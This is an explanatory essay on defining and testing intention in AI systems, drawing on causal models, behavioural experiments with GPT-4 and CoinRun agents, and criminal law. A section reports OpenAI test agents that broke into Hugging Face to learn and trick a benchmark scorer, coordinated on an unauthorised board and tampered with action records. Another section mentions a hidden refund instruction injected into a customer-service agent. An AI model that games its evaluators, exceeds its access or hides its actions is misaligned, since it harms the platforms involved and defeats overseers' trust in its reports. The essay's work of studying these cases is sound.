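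This answers Bennett's version, but a modeller can bring the problem back by having the bombs cause terrible injuries, which cause both death and the appearance of death. People with such injuries would look dead even if they somehow lived, so their deaths are again a side effect. The same reasoning applies to the fat man's explorers and to the agent in the loop, who would then intend the collision but not the death.

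In David Lewis's even harder variant, enemy leaders watch from far away and surrender when they see bombs explode over the city, an instant before anyone dies. The deaths play no part in the plan, so they are a side effect under both causal definitions. But this bomber hardly seems better than the original one.

One response is to let the agent's own concepts determine the variables, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest for the loop. If the bomber can't imagine the explosion without the deaths, a single variable should cover both. This fits the principle that intention depends on the agent's beliefs, but it implies that a bomber who knows enough anatomy to separate injury from death would intend less harm than one who doesn't, even if their plans are the same. A capable AI system may well represent such distinctions in great detail.

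The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question. His test is whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed as a result. In a diagram, one would look for an intended outcome that happens to the victims and leads to the harm, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. This condition covers the loop, the cave and Lewis's bomber.

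Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's test covers too much. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library and sends Sam away to a coffeehouse by inventing a story about music there. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and correctly foresees that one of them will kill Sam. Jack involved Sam in a trip that served his purpose and led to Sam's death, so Quinn's test groups him with the terror bomber. But he seems closer to the tactical bomber, because the death did nothing to help him. Quinn could require that the harm come from exactly the aspect of the trip that was useful to Jack. But then the test would no longer cover Bennett's bomber either, since he benefited only from his victims seeming dead, and the problem of closeness would return.

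According to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged. One reason may be that people's judgements about these cases aren't neutral evidence. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia's example is an agent who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Someone may feel that this agent intended the workman's death, but that an agent who did the same to save five people did not. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so under a causal definition either both agents intended the death or neither did. The cases also lack detail. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, argues that the usual story of the two bombers doesn't specify their psychologies or their worlds fully enough to test the doctrine.

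For many harms, the choice of variables doesn't affect whether the harm counts as intended. A modeller can divide the damage to Alice's car into scorched paint, burst tyres and a ruined engine, and all of it remains a side effect, because nothing that happens to the car leads to the payment. The choice matters when the harm is closely tied to something the agent needs. In those cases, it seems sensible to choose the variables before working out whether the harm was intended, and to report whether other reasonable choices would change the result.

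### What to compare the act with

The reference policies can change the verdict as much as the variables. It might seem natural to compare an act with every alternative, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this can go wrong. A philanthropist called Daniel can fund one of two programmes. One supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and the other supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and running either programme costs 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. Daniel chooses the first:

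| Guaranteed if he chooses otherwise | Other programme | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the other programme is a reference policy, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch to it. The schools form a minimal set by themselves, so he appears not to care about the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he would give up his programme only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends both.

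Doing nothing isn't always the right comparison either. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save a third person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves the third person. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends only to save a life. If the reference set also includes saving the two, he also intends to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever acts are appropriate from relevant points of view, such as the cheapest act or the socially best one. For an AI system that has done harm, this would be a reason to include a safe way of doing the same job.

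Another difficulty with the 2018 definition is that the agent intends nothing if the reference set contains an equally good alternative, because the act is then no better than that alternative even when no outcomes are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues' recommender has two optimal policies, so an observer who compares one only with the other will find no intention under either definition. The definitions explain why an agent preferred one option to another, but not why it chose between options that it values equally.

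### Limits and later work

The 2024 definition covers agents that make a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. Ward and colleagues argue that this captures the commitment involved in intending a later result, because the policy fixes what the agent will do. They leave models with several decisions to future work. An agent that switches plans halfway through therefore has to be modelled as having chosen one policy that included the switch.

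Checking minimality can take a lot of computation. With 20 variables there are already about a million sets to consider, before counting the possible settings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem for their definition belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. They expect practical cases to be easier, because an agent's utility usually depends on few outcomes. If the sets never need more than a fixed number of variables, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

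Both definitions also need utilities for situations that may be impossible. Whether they count Bob's payment as intended depends on what he would gain if the insurer paid for a garage that was still standing. Ashton asks whether an agent should receive the utility of a payout when nothing has happened to justify one. An influence diagram at least gives an answer, because the utility node's function assigns a utility to every combination of its parents' values. For a trained system, that function may be a guess about cases that never arose in training.

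Some learning systems may lack the beliefs that the definition requires. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions tend to bring reward without learning to predict their effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of intention to such systems. In Duff's account, a person acts with the intention of producing a result if they want it, believe that the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. The account does not explicitly require planning. If training rewards a result and makes the acts that produce it more frequent, the system can plausibly be said to want the result. But the paper concedes that attributing belief to a system with no model of what its acts will do may stretch the idea of belief too far. Without a subjective model, one cannot guarantee an outcome and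 recalculate the utilities, as the definition requires.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this difficulty by applying Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system. An outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This works for a system built to deceive, but it can overlook ways of reaching a goal that the system discovered for itself. For example, engineers who built a recommender to get clicks may never have considered that it could get more by polarising its users.

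Other researchers build on an older tradition that gives software agents explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Ward and colleagues object that frameworks in this tradition usually treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it, and are hard to combine with statistical learning. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) draws on the tradition to define intention for agents that act over many steps with perfect information about their situation. It describes agreement on a formal definition as an open problem, and cites a standard textbook on multi-agent systems in which Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

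## Testing intention by changing the situation

To work out what Bob intended, we had to know what each outcome was worth to him and what he believed. Developers rarely have this information about a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, behavioural definition that an observer can apply without knowing the system's utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome, makes sure the system knows it is guaranteed, and checks whether the system acts differently. If Bob puts the matches away after hearing that the insurer will pay whether or not his garage burns, he was going to light the fire to get the payment.

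### The behavioural definition

The definition treats a system as a "policy oracle", written $\Gamma$. This is a function that takes a causal model, with or without interventions, and returns the policy the system would follow in it. The model $\mathcal M$ describes the world as it is and needs no utility nodes. Let $\pi=\Gamma(\mathcal M)$ be the system's actual policy. The system behaviourally intends to cause the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf O$ in setting $\mathbf e$ if there is a set $\mathbf Y$ that includes $\mathbf O$, with a set of settings for each variable, such that

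$$\Gamma(\mathcal M)\neq\Gamma(\mathcal M_{\mathbf Y_{\pi\mid \mathbf W}}).$$

The subscript and the conditions on the sets, including minimality, are the same as in the subjective definition.

The observer therefore looks for a change of policy rather than comparing utilities, and doesn't have to choose reference policies, because the system shows what it would do instead. But every change counts, whatever the reason for it. A chatbot that rewrites its answer whenever a prompt gets longer would count as intending any outcome that an experimenter guaranteed in an extra sentence. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

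They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if two conditions hold:

- The system is robustly optimal, which means that its policy maximises expected utility after every intervention.
- The system follows a policy instead of an alternative only if the policy has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under $\pi$ doesn't change how good $\pi$ is. If an optimal system switches to another policy $\hat\pi$, then $\hat\pi$ must be at least as good as $\pi$ once the outcomes are fixed, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, if $\hat\pi$ is strictly better once the outcomes are fixed, an optimal system must switch. If the two are equally good, optimality allows either, so the proof needs the second condition.

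Bob's garage is an example. If he knows that he will lose it anyway, setting the fire and doing nothing are both worth 40, so an optimal Bob could do either. Under the subjective definition, he intends to lose the garage, because a tie is enough. An observer can confirm this only if Bob doesn't set the fire in that situation. If he still sets it out of habit, his behaviour doesn't change, and the observer will wrongly class the loss as a side effect. The second condition rules this out by requiring that Bob set the fire only if he gains by it.

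The condition makes sense only relative to some default, which for Bob is doing nothing. In the proof, the alternative is a baseline that the agent leaves only to get more utility. Without a baseline, the recommender with two optimal policies would break the condition whichever one it followed. For many acts, the effort involved makes a rule for ties unnecessary. If striking a match lowers Bob's utility by 1 point, setting fire to the doomed garage is worth 39 and doing nothing is worth 40, so he stays at home.

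The first condition is much harder to meet. A system that is optimal after every intervention in the real world must have accurate beliefs about that world, so the theorem doesn't cover Bob when he hasn't read the insurer's letter. Ward and colleagues argue that the theorem applies approximately to systems that adapt well. They cite a result by Richens and Everitt that such systems must encode an approximate causal model of their environment.

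### Two agents that ran for the coin

Ward and colleagues first applied the definition to experiments that Langosco, Rohin Shah and others had published in 2022. The experiments used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The player starts at the left end of each level, and by default the coin is at the right end. One agent trained only on such levels, and another trained on levels with the coin in many different places.

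In an ordinary level, both agents should seem to want the coin, since they run to the end and get it. The experimenters then put the coin directly in front of the agent, which all but guaranteed that the agent would get it. The agent from the default training ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. The agent from the varied training collected the coin and no longer ran to the end. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent had intended to get the coin.

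The negative result establishes less than the positive one. It shows that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself, but the coin might have been one of several reasons that were sufficient only together, like Alice's reasons for giving to charity. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to guarantee the coin together with other outcomes, and Ward and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every combination. The experiment also doesn't establish what the first agent did intend. Reaching the end of the level is the obvious candidate, but to test that, the experimenters would have to guarantee it too, for example by moving the end of the level next to the agent.

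### GPT-4, the ambulance and the banana

With a language model, an experimenter can guarantee an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and treated any change in the meaning of its response as a change of policy.

In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended a regular-strength aspirin for anyone without an allergy. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had given its original answer to get the user to seek medical help.

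This is plausible, but the extra sentence may have made aspirin look like better advice as well as guaranteeing an outcome, because an ambulance on its way suggests that somebody has already taken the symptoms seriously. A useful control would be a sentence that suggests the same thing without guaranteeing help, such as a remark that a nurse also suspects a heart attack.

The other test had a control of this kind. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit for the user to guess. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that this was a great choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it approved of the apple but kept hinting at a yellow fruit that monkeys love, so it wasn't responding to the name of any fruit in the same way. By the definition,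 GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and didn't intend the user to say "apple".

A further version added an intermediate step. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and mentioned a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to getting them to say "banana". Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended the intermediate step as well as the final one, as the definition requires for means.

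This last piece of evidence is weaker than the comparison with the apple, because the user said "monkey" after GPT-4 had hinted at it in the same conversation. A direct test would compare two conversations, one of which begins with the user mentioning a monkey. Since GPT-4 was given its goal in the instructions, the banana tests mainly check that the method can detect an intention the experimenters already knew about, which is sensible to do before using it to look for unknown ones.

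Ward and colleagues present all of these as demonstrations, with one exchange for each condition. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its responses to the same prompt can differ. To attribute a difference to the guarantee, an experimenter needs to run each prompt many times and compare how often each kind of response occurs. An observer can also miss an intention that a system has, because a system that doesn't believe the guarantee will carry on as before. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, for example, may not have believed the sponsor.

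### A translation with two explanations

Ward and colleagues also report a case in which the test seems to fail. GPT-4 translated a French text containing dangerous instructions when a user asked it to. The user then repeated the request, but named what the text described and said they already knew how to do it, and GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to give the user dangerous knowledge, because its behaviour changed when the user already had that knowledge.

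On one reading, the verdict is wrong because GPT-4 hadn't recognised what the text was about, just as Louis hadn't recognised his uncle. The added sentence named the subject, and GPT-4 refused because it now understood what it was translating. If so, it had passed on the dangerous knowledge without intending to.

On the other reading, GPT-4 understood the text from the start. Its training had rewarded it for being both helpful and harmless, and it gave priority to helpfulness when the request was an ordinary translation, but to harmlessness once the subject was named. If this reading is correct, Ward and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have intentionally given the user the knowledge.

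The added sentence did two things at once: it guaranteed the outcome and it named the subject. An experimenter could separate these with two more prompts. The predictions below are for illustration and do not come from the paper:

| Added to the request | If naming the subject caused the refusal | If GPT-4 translated only to inform the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | translates | translates |
| Names the subject | refuses | translates |
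| User knows the content, subject not named | translates | has no reason to translate |

These prompts could show that the refusal is no evidence of an intention to inform. But they wouldn't show which of the two readings is right, because under both, GPT-4 refuses when the user names the subject. The readings differ over whether naming the subject changed GPT-4's beliefs or its aims, and its behaviour depends on both together. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same obstacle to inferring an agent's reward and planner from its behaviour.

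Other evidence might help. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the text is about would show only that it can recognise the subject, not that it did so while translating. One could also look for the subject in the model's internal activity during the translation, much as researchers reconstructed GPT-OSS-20B's map of a grid. The behavioural definition gives the right answer by itself only if the observer's causal model matches the system's own, and nobody knows whether it did in this case.

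### Scoring how close a policy comes

Under the behavioural definition, an agent either intends an outcome or does not. For agents whose actions have uncertain effects, *Towards Responsible AI* proposes two measures of degree, called agency and the intention quotient. The thesis uses them to analyse an autonomous system's past actions and help determine responsibility for harm.

In the simplest case, three probabilities are enough. Choose a state, such as the mouse having the cheese. Let $p_\pi$ be the probability of reaching it under the agent's actual policy, and let $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. Then

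$$\text{agency}=p_{\max}-p_{\min},\qquad \text{intention quotient}=\frac{p_\pi-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}.$$

Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter for the state. The quotient is 1 if the agent does everything possible to reach the state, and 0 if it does everything possible to avoid it. The numbers for the mouse on ice are:

| Mouse | Chance of cheese | Agency | Intention quotient |
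|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Goes right 80% of the time | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Goes either way at random | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Always goes left | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Slips half the time, any policy | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

The formula resembles the measure of goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues used for language models, but its baseline is the worst possible policy rather than random behaviour. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, it distinguishes a mouse that reliably gets the cheese from one that reliably misses it. Measuring agency separately from the quotient also helps in judging harm. If a car hits someone on a road so icy that no driver could have stopped, agency is close to zero, and even a quotient of 1 would be poor evidence that the car was trying to hit anyone.

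However, a single scenario can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. Bob could have guaranteed or prevented each of his three outcomes, and he guaranteed them all, so each has an agency and a quotient of 1. When the evidence is inconclusive, the thesis's method generates counterfactual scenarios and adds the results to the record. For Bob, a good scenario would offer an easier way to burn down the garage without destroying Alice's car. If he takes it, the quotient for the car falls to 0, while those for the garage and the payment stay at 1.

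Both methods therefore depend on well-chosen changes to the situation. An investigator with a good model of the environment can calculate the quotient without having to convince the agent of anything, which is a practical advantage. But the calculation requires the probabilities of reaching the state under the best and worst possible policies, and these would be hard to estimate for a language model with access to the internet.

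### Rerunning an agent from a chosen step

Investigators can put a software agent back into the same situation and let it choose again, which they can't do with a person. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this for agents based on language models. The tool records all the information the agent had at each step, restores that state, changes something, and lets the agent continue.

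The tool treats the run as a structural causal model. The model's policy produces each action, the environment returns a result, and a function chosen by the user scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The investigator can make five kinds of intervention at a step:

- have the same model choose its action again
- force a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
- edit the history that the agent sees
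- switch to another model from that step on

The model's choices are partly random, so the same intervention can produce different outcomes. The tool therefore repeats the run many times and reports a confidence interval. As a baseline, it lets the model choose again without changing anything else, which measures how much the outcome depended on that one choice.

Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent decides on a refund half the time and that nothing else is random:

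| Rerun from | Chance of a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 0.5 |
| Deciding | 0.5 |
| Issuing the refund | 1 |
| Writing the confirmation | 1 |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as deciding, but only because a rerun from the lookup includes a new decision. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference. Here that step is the decision, not the later step that issued the refund.

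In one of Shah's test models, the outcome is bad only if two separate steps both go wrong. Rerunning from one step at a time exaggerates the total effect, because each step can look almost fully responsible. The tool divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. It gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0, for a sum of 0.909, compared with the correct total of 0.91.

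These checks use small artificial models with known answers, which is a reasonable place to start but far from a real incident. Language models do badly when asked to read a transcript and pick the step that caused the failure. The best accuracy was about 14% on one benchmark that Shah cites, and Shah doesn't report how the replay tool does on it. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because rerunning an agent that can send real payments would send the payments again.

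Replay can find the step that caused an outcome without showing why the agent took it. The customer-service agent's decision caused the refund whether the agent was following the hidden instruction or just trying to please an unhappy customer. But replay could also be used to test for reasons. To apply Ward and colleagues' test, an investigator could return to the moment before the decision, edit the history so that some outcome was already certain, and run the agent enough times to distinguish a change of policy from chance differences from the baseline.

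### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of success. There has been more than one explanation of the attack's purpose. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

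METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

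The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined, all in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
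| Find a solution or the records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The totals work out to more than three reasons per agent on average. When the AI analysts had to name one primary motive, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want earlier records for what they revealed about the scorer. METR also didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

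What the agents could already do is in some ways better evidence of their intent than what they wrote. Days before the attack, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. This set up an accidental version of the behavioural test, because they would have had no reason to go on if they had only wanted the flags. They did go on, because they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. To many agents, this requirement seemed impossible to meet honestly, because their tasks had no solution of the intended kind.

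The belief was false. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. As with Bob and the unread letter, the attack makes sense only in the agents' subjective model.

A later episode looks like another accidental test. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs under attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of a connection, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. The whole attack also wound down when the agents weren't finding what they wanted, but a large share of them had stopped running at the same moment, probably for an unrelated reason.

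The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a stated reason might not be what moved the agent. An agent might have joined because others had, then written down the reason that was circulating on the board. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined quickly, and one wrote that the attack was out of scope but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The AI analysts were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. However, METR looked for signs that agents had manipulated their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although many agents had tried to tamper with the record of their actions.

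A causal test would put copies of the agents back at the point just before they joined, in a sealed simulation, and guarantee one of the possible aims. For the two main motives, the predictions would be:

| What the agent already has | Wants to understand the scorer | Wants solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | joins | joins |
| The scorer's code, with a transcript check in it | doesn't join | joins |
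| Solutions that would pass the check | may not join | doesn't join |

The scorer's code has to include the check that the agents feared. If they learned that there was no check, both kinds of agent would stop, because they could submit their flags at once without the code or the solutions. The last row is less informative because an agent that wanted to understand the scorer only in order to pass would also lose interest once it had a solution. An agent with both motives might stop only when it had both the code and the solutions, so the experimenter would have to try providing them together as well.

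Testing for imitation requires a separate run in which the agent receives the same information about Hugging Face but sees no sign that others are joining. Each of these reruns would also need a control message on an irrelevant subject, because a note about the scorer, like the translation, could have unintended effects, such as making the agent suspect that somebody was watching.

METR couldn't have run this test on most of the agents. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%, was available, but its reasons for joining may have been different. A faithful rerun would also be difficult because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, some had gaps, and the test would need a simulated message board where hundreds of other agents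 responded to what the copy wrote. A smaller experiment on the decision to join would be easier to build, but OpenAI would still have to restore access to the main model.

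## Purpose and knowledge in criminal law

Under the causal definition, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car. A court might still convict him of destroying it, because he knew his fire would burn it. Most crimes require a mental element, called mens rea, in addition to the act, and for many crimes knowing that a harm will follow is enough. A test of intention therefore covers only part of what a court would consider.

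### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, drafted the *Model Penal Code* as a template for state legislatures. Creim and Burrow (2025), in *The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)*, count thirty US states that use its approach to mens rea, either fully or in a mixture with older common law. The Code distinguishes between a person's conduct, the circumstances and the results. For results, it sets four levels of culpability:

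| Level | What it requires | Bob and the car |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | no |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | yes |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" | yes |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | yes |

For recklessness and negligence, ignoring or overlooking the risk must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Anyone who meets a higher level also meets the lower ones. If a law doesn't name a level, recklessness is enough.

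People find these levels hard to tell apart. Creim and Burrow describe an early experiment by Severance, Goodman and Loftus in which participants reliably distinguished negligence from purpose, but none of the finer distinctions reached statistical significance. In later experiments, participants did reasonably well but sometimes confused neighbouring levels. Prospective jurors were also willing to convict defendants of a more serious mental state than the defendants had shown, if they thought the defendants morally blameworthy for other reasons. This resembles Knobe's finding about intentional action and is one reason to want a test whose result doesn't depend on how bad the harm was.

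### Intention in English law

English law uses "intention" for both of the top two levels, purpose and knowledge, whereas in the Code "intentionally" means only "purposely". Direct intention is close to what the Code calls purpose. Oblique intention covers side effects that a person foresees but doesn't aim at, and is close to what the Code calls knowledge. Jeremy Bentham coined the term "oblique intention" and applied it to a hunter who shoots at a stag knowing he is just as likely to hit the king.

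Later courts required much more than an even chance. In *Regina v Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, replaced a murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge advised judges to leave the meaning of intention to the jury's good sense. In the rare cases that depend on foresight, he wrote, the defendant must have foreseen a probability "little short of overwhelming". He suggested that jurors ask whether death or serious injury was a natural consequence of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. If both were true, they could infer that he intended it.

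Foresight was therefore evidence of intention, not a kind of intention. A legal commentary, *Woollin*, notes one exception. Lord Bridge treated a result as intentional if the defendant foresaw it as a "moral certainty". His example was a man who, solely to escape pursuit, boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. The man intends to travel to Manchester although he has no wish to be there. The causal definition gives the opposite answer, since he would be no less keen to board if he were guaranteed to end up in Manchester anyway.

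In *R v Nedrick* (1986), a man had set fire to a house and killed a child inside. The Court of Appeal replaced Lord Bridge's "natural consequence" with "virtual certainty". The House of Lords confirmed this in *Regina v Woollin* (1998), where a father had thrown his baby onto a hard surface in anger. Under this test, a jury can find that a defendant intended a result he didn't want if two conditions hold:

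- The result was a virtually certain consequence of his actions, barring some unforeseen intervention.
- He appreciated that it was.

The trial judge had told the jury that a "substantial risk" was enough for intention. According to Legum's *R v. Woollin*, a summary of the case, Lord Steyn held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. He also said that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". The direction for juries is more cautious, because it specifies when they may not find intention but not when they must.

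The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, illustrates oblique intention with a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He would be happy for the passengers to survive, but knows that they almost certainly won't. Their deaths don't help him get the money, so under the causal definition they are a side effect. Under *Woollin*, a jury can find that he intended to kill them, which is enough for murder. Under the Code, he killed them knowingly but not purposely.

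Neither system requires a person to think that his purpose is likely to succeed. An assassin who takes a very long shot still has the purpose of killing, because that is what he is trying to do. In a case from Oxford University Press' *guidance on answering questions in the book*, a student guide, Peter kills Olive by a method he thought unlikely to work. He intended her death because he acted in order to cause it, so the jury doesn't need the virtual certainty test. A friend of Olive's then sets fire to Peter's house to terrify him, and Peter dies. The friend didn't aim to kill anyone, so the test applies, and it probably isn't met because the death wasn't virtually certain.

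### What an algorithm needs to have intent

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* adapts these legal ideas for software that learns its own behaviour. It begins with ten requirements that a system and its environment must meet before anyone can judge its intent. Each has a close counterpart in the causal models described earlier:

| Ashton's requirement | Counterpart in a causal influence model |
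|---|---|
| A world with a measurable state | Chance nodes |
| Actions that the agent chooses | Decision nodes |
| A definition of likelihood | Probabilities of the exogenous variables |
| A definition of causation | Interventions |
| Feasible models of how actions change the world | Graph and functions |
| Results that the actions cause | Variables downstream of the decision |
| The agent's own causal model | Subjective model |
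| An accepted causal model of the world | Objective model |
| Plans, which may depend on the state of the world | Policy |
| Aims | Utility nodes |

The requirement of plans excludes a learning system that is still trying out actions at random. Such a system acts to find out what will happen, so it is hard to say that it intends the results. The requirement of aims demands only that the agent prefer at least one state of the world to the others. Ashton later shortened the list to two essentials, a causal model and some ordering of preferences.

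Ashton then sets out what a good definition of intent should do. The final list has seven items:

- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
- The result need not be likely.
- The agent's own judgement of causes and probabilities is what counts.
- Intent does not depend on success.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the steps necessary to reach it.
- An agent can obliquely intend a side effect.
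- An agent intends the result of a future action only if it is committed to that action.

Under an earlier list of twelve requirements, the agent must also be aware of the result, be free to choose, act, and have a causal link to the result, and a court must judge the agent's intent as it was at the time of the act.

Ward and colleagues checked their causal definition against the seven criteria and concluded that it meets all except the one about side effects. The criterion about success needs some care, because their definition covers outcomes that the agent intentionally causes in a particular setting, and a sniper who misses hasn't caused a death. To identify an attempted murder, an observer has to ask whether the sniper would have intentionally caused the death with the same shot in another possible setting, such as one with less wind.

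### Direct, oblique and ulterior intent

Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions. An agent directly intends a result of its action if:

1. It could have chosen a different action.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
4. It aims at the result or desires it.

The last condition is the difficult one, because software may have no component that anyone can identify as an aim. The 2021 version therefore allowed an "implicit aim", which required only that the agent had an alternative it knew was less likely to cause the result. Ashton's example was someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But this condition also covers Alice's car, since Bob could have stayed at home. It counts every avoidable side effect that the agent foresaw as directly intended, however improbable,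 and so fails to distinguish purpose from either knowledge or recklessness.

Ashton later replaced the implicit aim with a counterfactual one, under which an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen another action had this one been unable to produce that result. Bob wouldn't light a fire that couldn't get him the insurance money, but he would light one that couldn't damage the car, so the definition classifies his outcomes correctly. However, it gives the wrong answer for the man with two insurance policies, as the 2015 definition did, because it tests what the agent would do if an outcome were impossible, not if it were guaranteed.

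A separate clause on means says that an agent also intends any result that is a necessary step towards something it directly intends, provided its actions cause that result. English law has a precedent in *R v Smith* (1960), where a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, even though he hoped to reduce corruption. The same reasoning applies to Bob's garage.

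An agent obliquely intends a result $x$ of its action if:

1. It intends some other result $y$ by the same action.
2. It isn't acting to avoid $x$, so $y$ is not the opposite of $x$ or of anything necessary for $x$.
3. It would judge one of two things almost certainly true: that the action causes $x$, or that the action causes $x$ if $y$ comes about.

The deaths of the bomber's passengers meet all three conditions. A court might find this definition easier to apply than direct intent, because it doesn't require establishing what the agent thinks of the deaths or exactly what $y$ is, as long as there is one.

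Ulterior intent concerns future actions. An agent has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies around a no-fly zone in good weather and through it in the rain. Even on a dry day, the drone conditionally intends to enter the zone, because its policy already commits it to doing so when it rains.

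The Code also counts a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had no intent to kill because he would have killed the driver only if the driver refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence.

### Which parts match

The next table compares the legal notions with the nearest thing in a causal model:

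| In law | In a causal model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: an end | An outcome that gave the agent a reason to act | close |
| Purpose: a means | The same | close, but an extra reason to act can hide a means |
| Conditional purpose | An outcome that the agent intends only in some settings | close |
| Knowledge of a result | A probability near 1 in the subjective model | needs a test of belief |
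| Knowledge of a circumstance | A belief about a variable that the agent can't affect | needs a test of belief |
| Recklessness | A substantial probability in the subjective model | partial, since the model has no standard for which risks are justified |
| Negligence | A risk missing from the subjective model | none without an outside standard |

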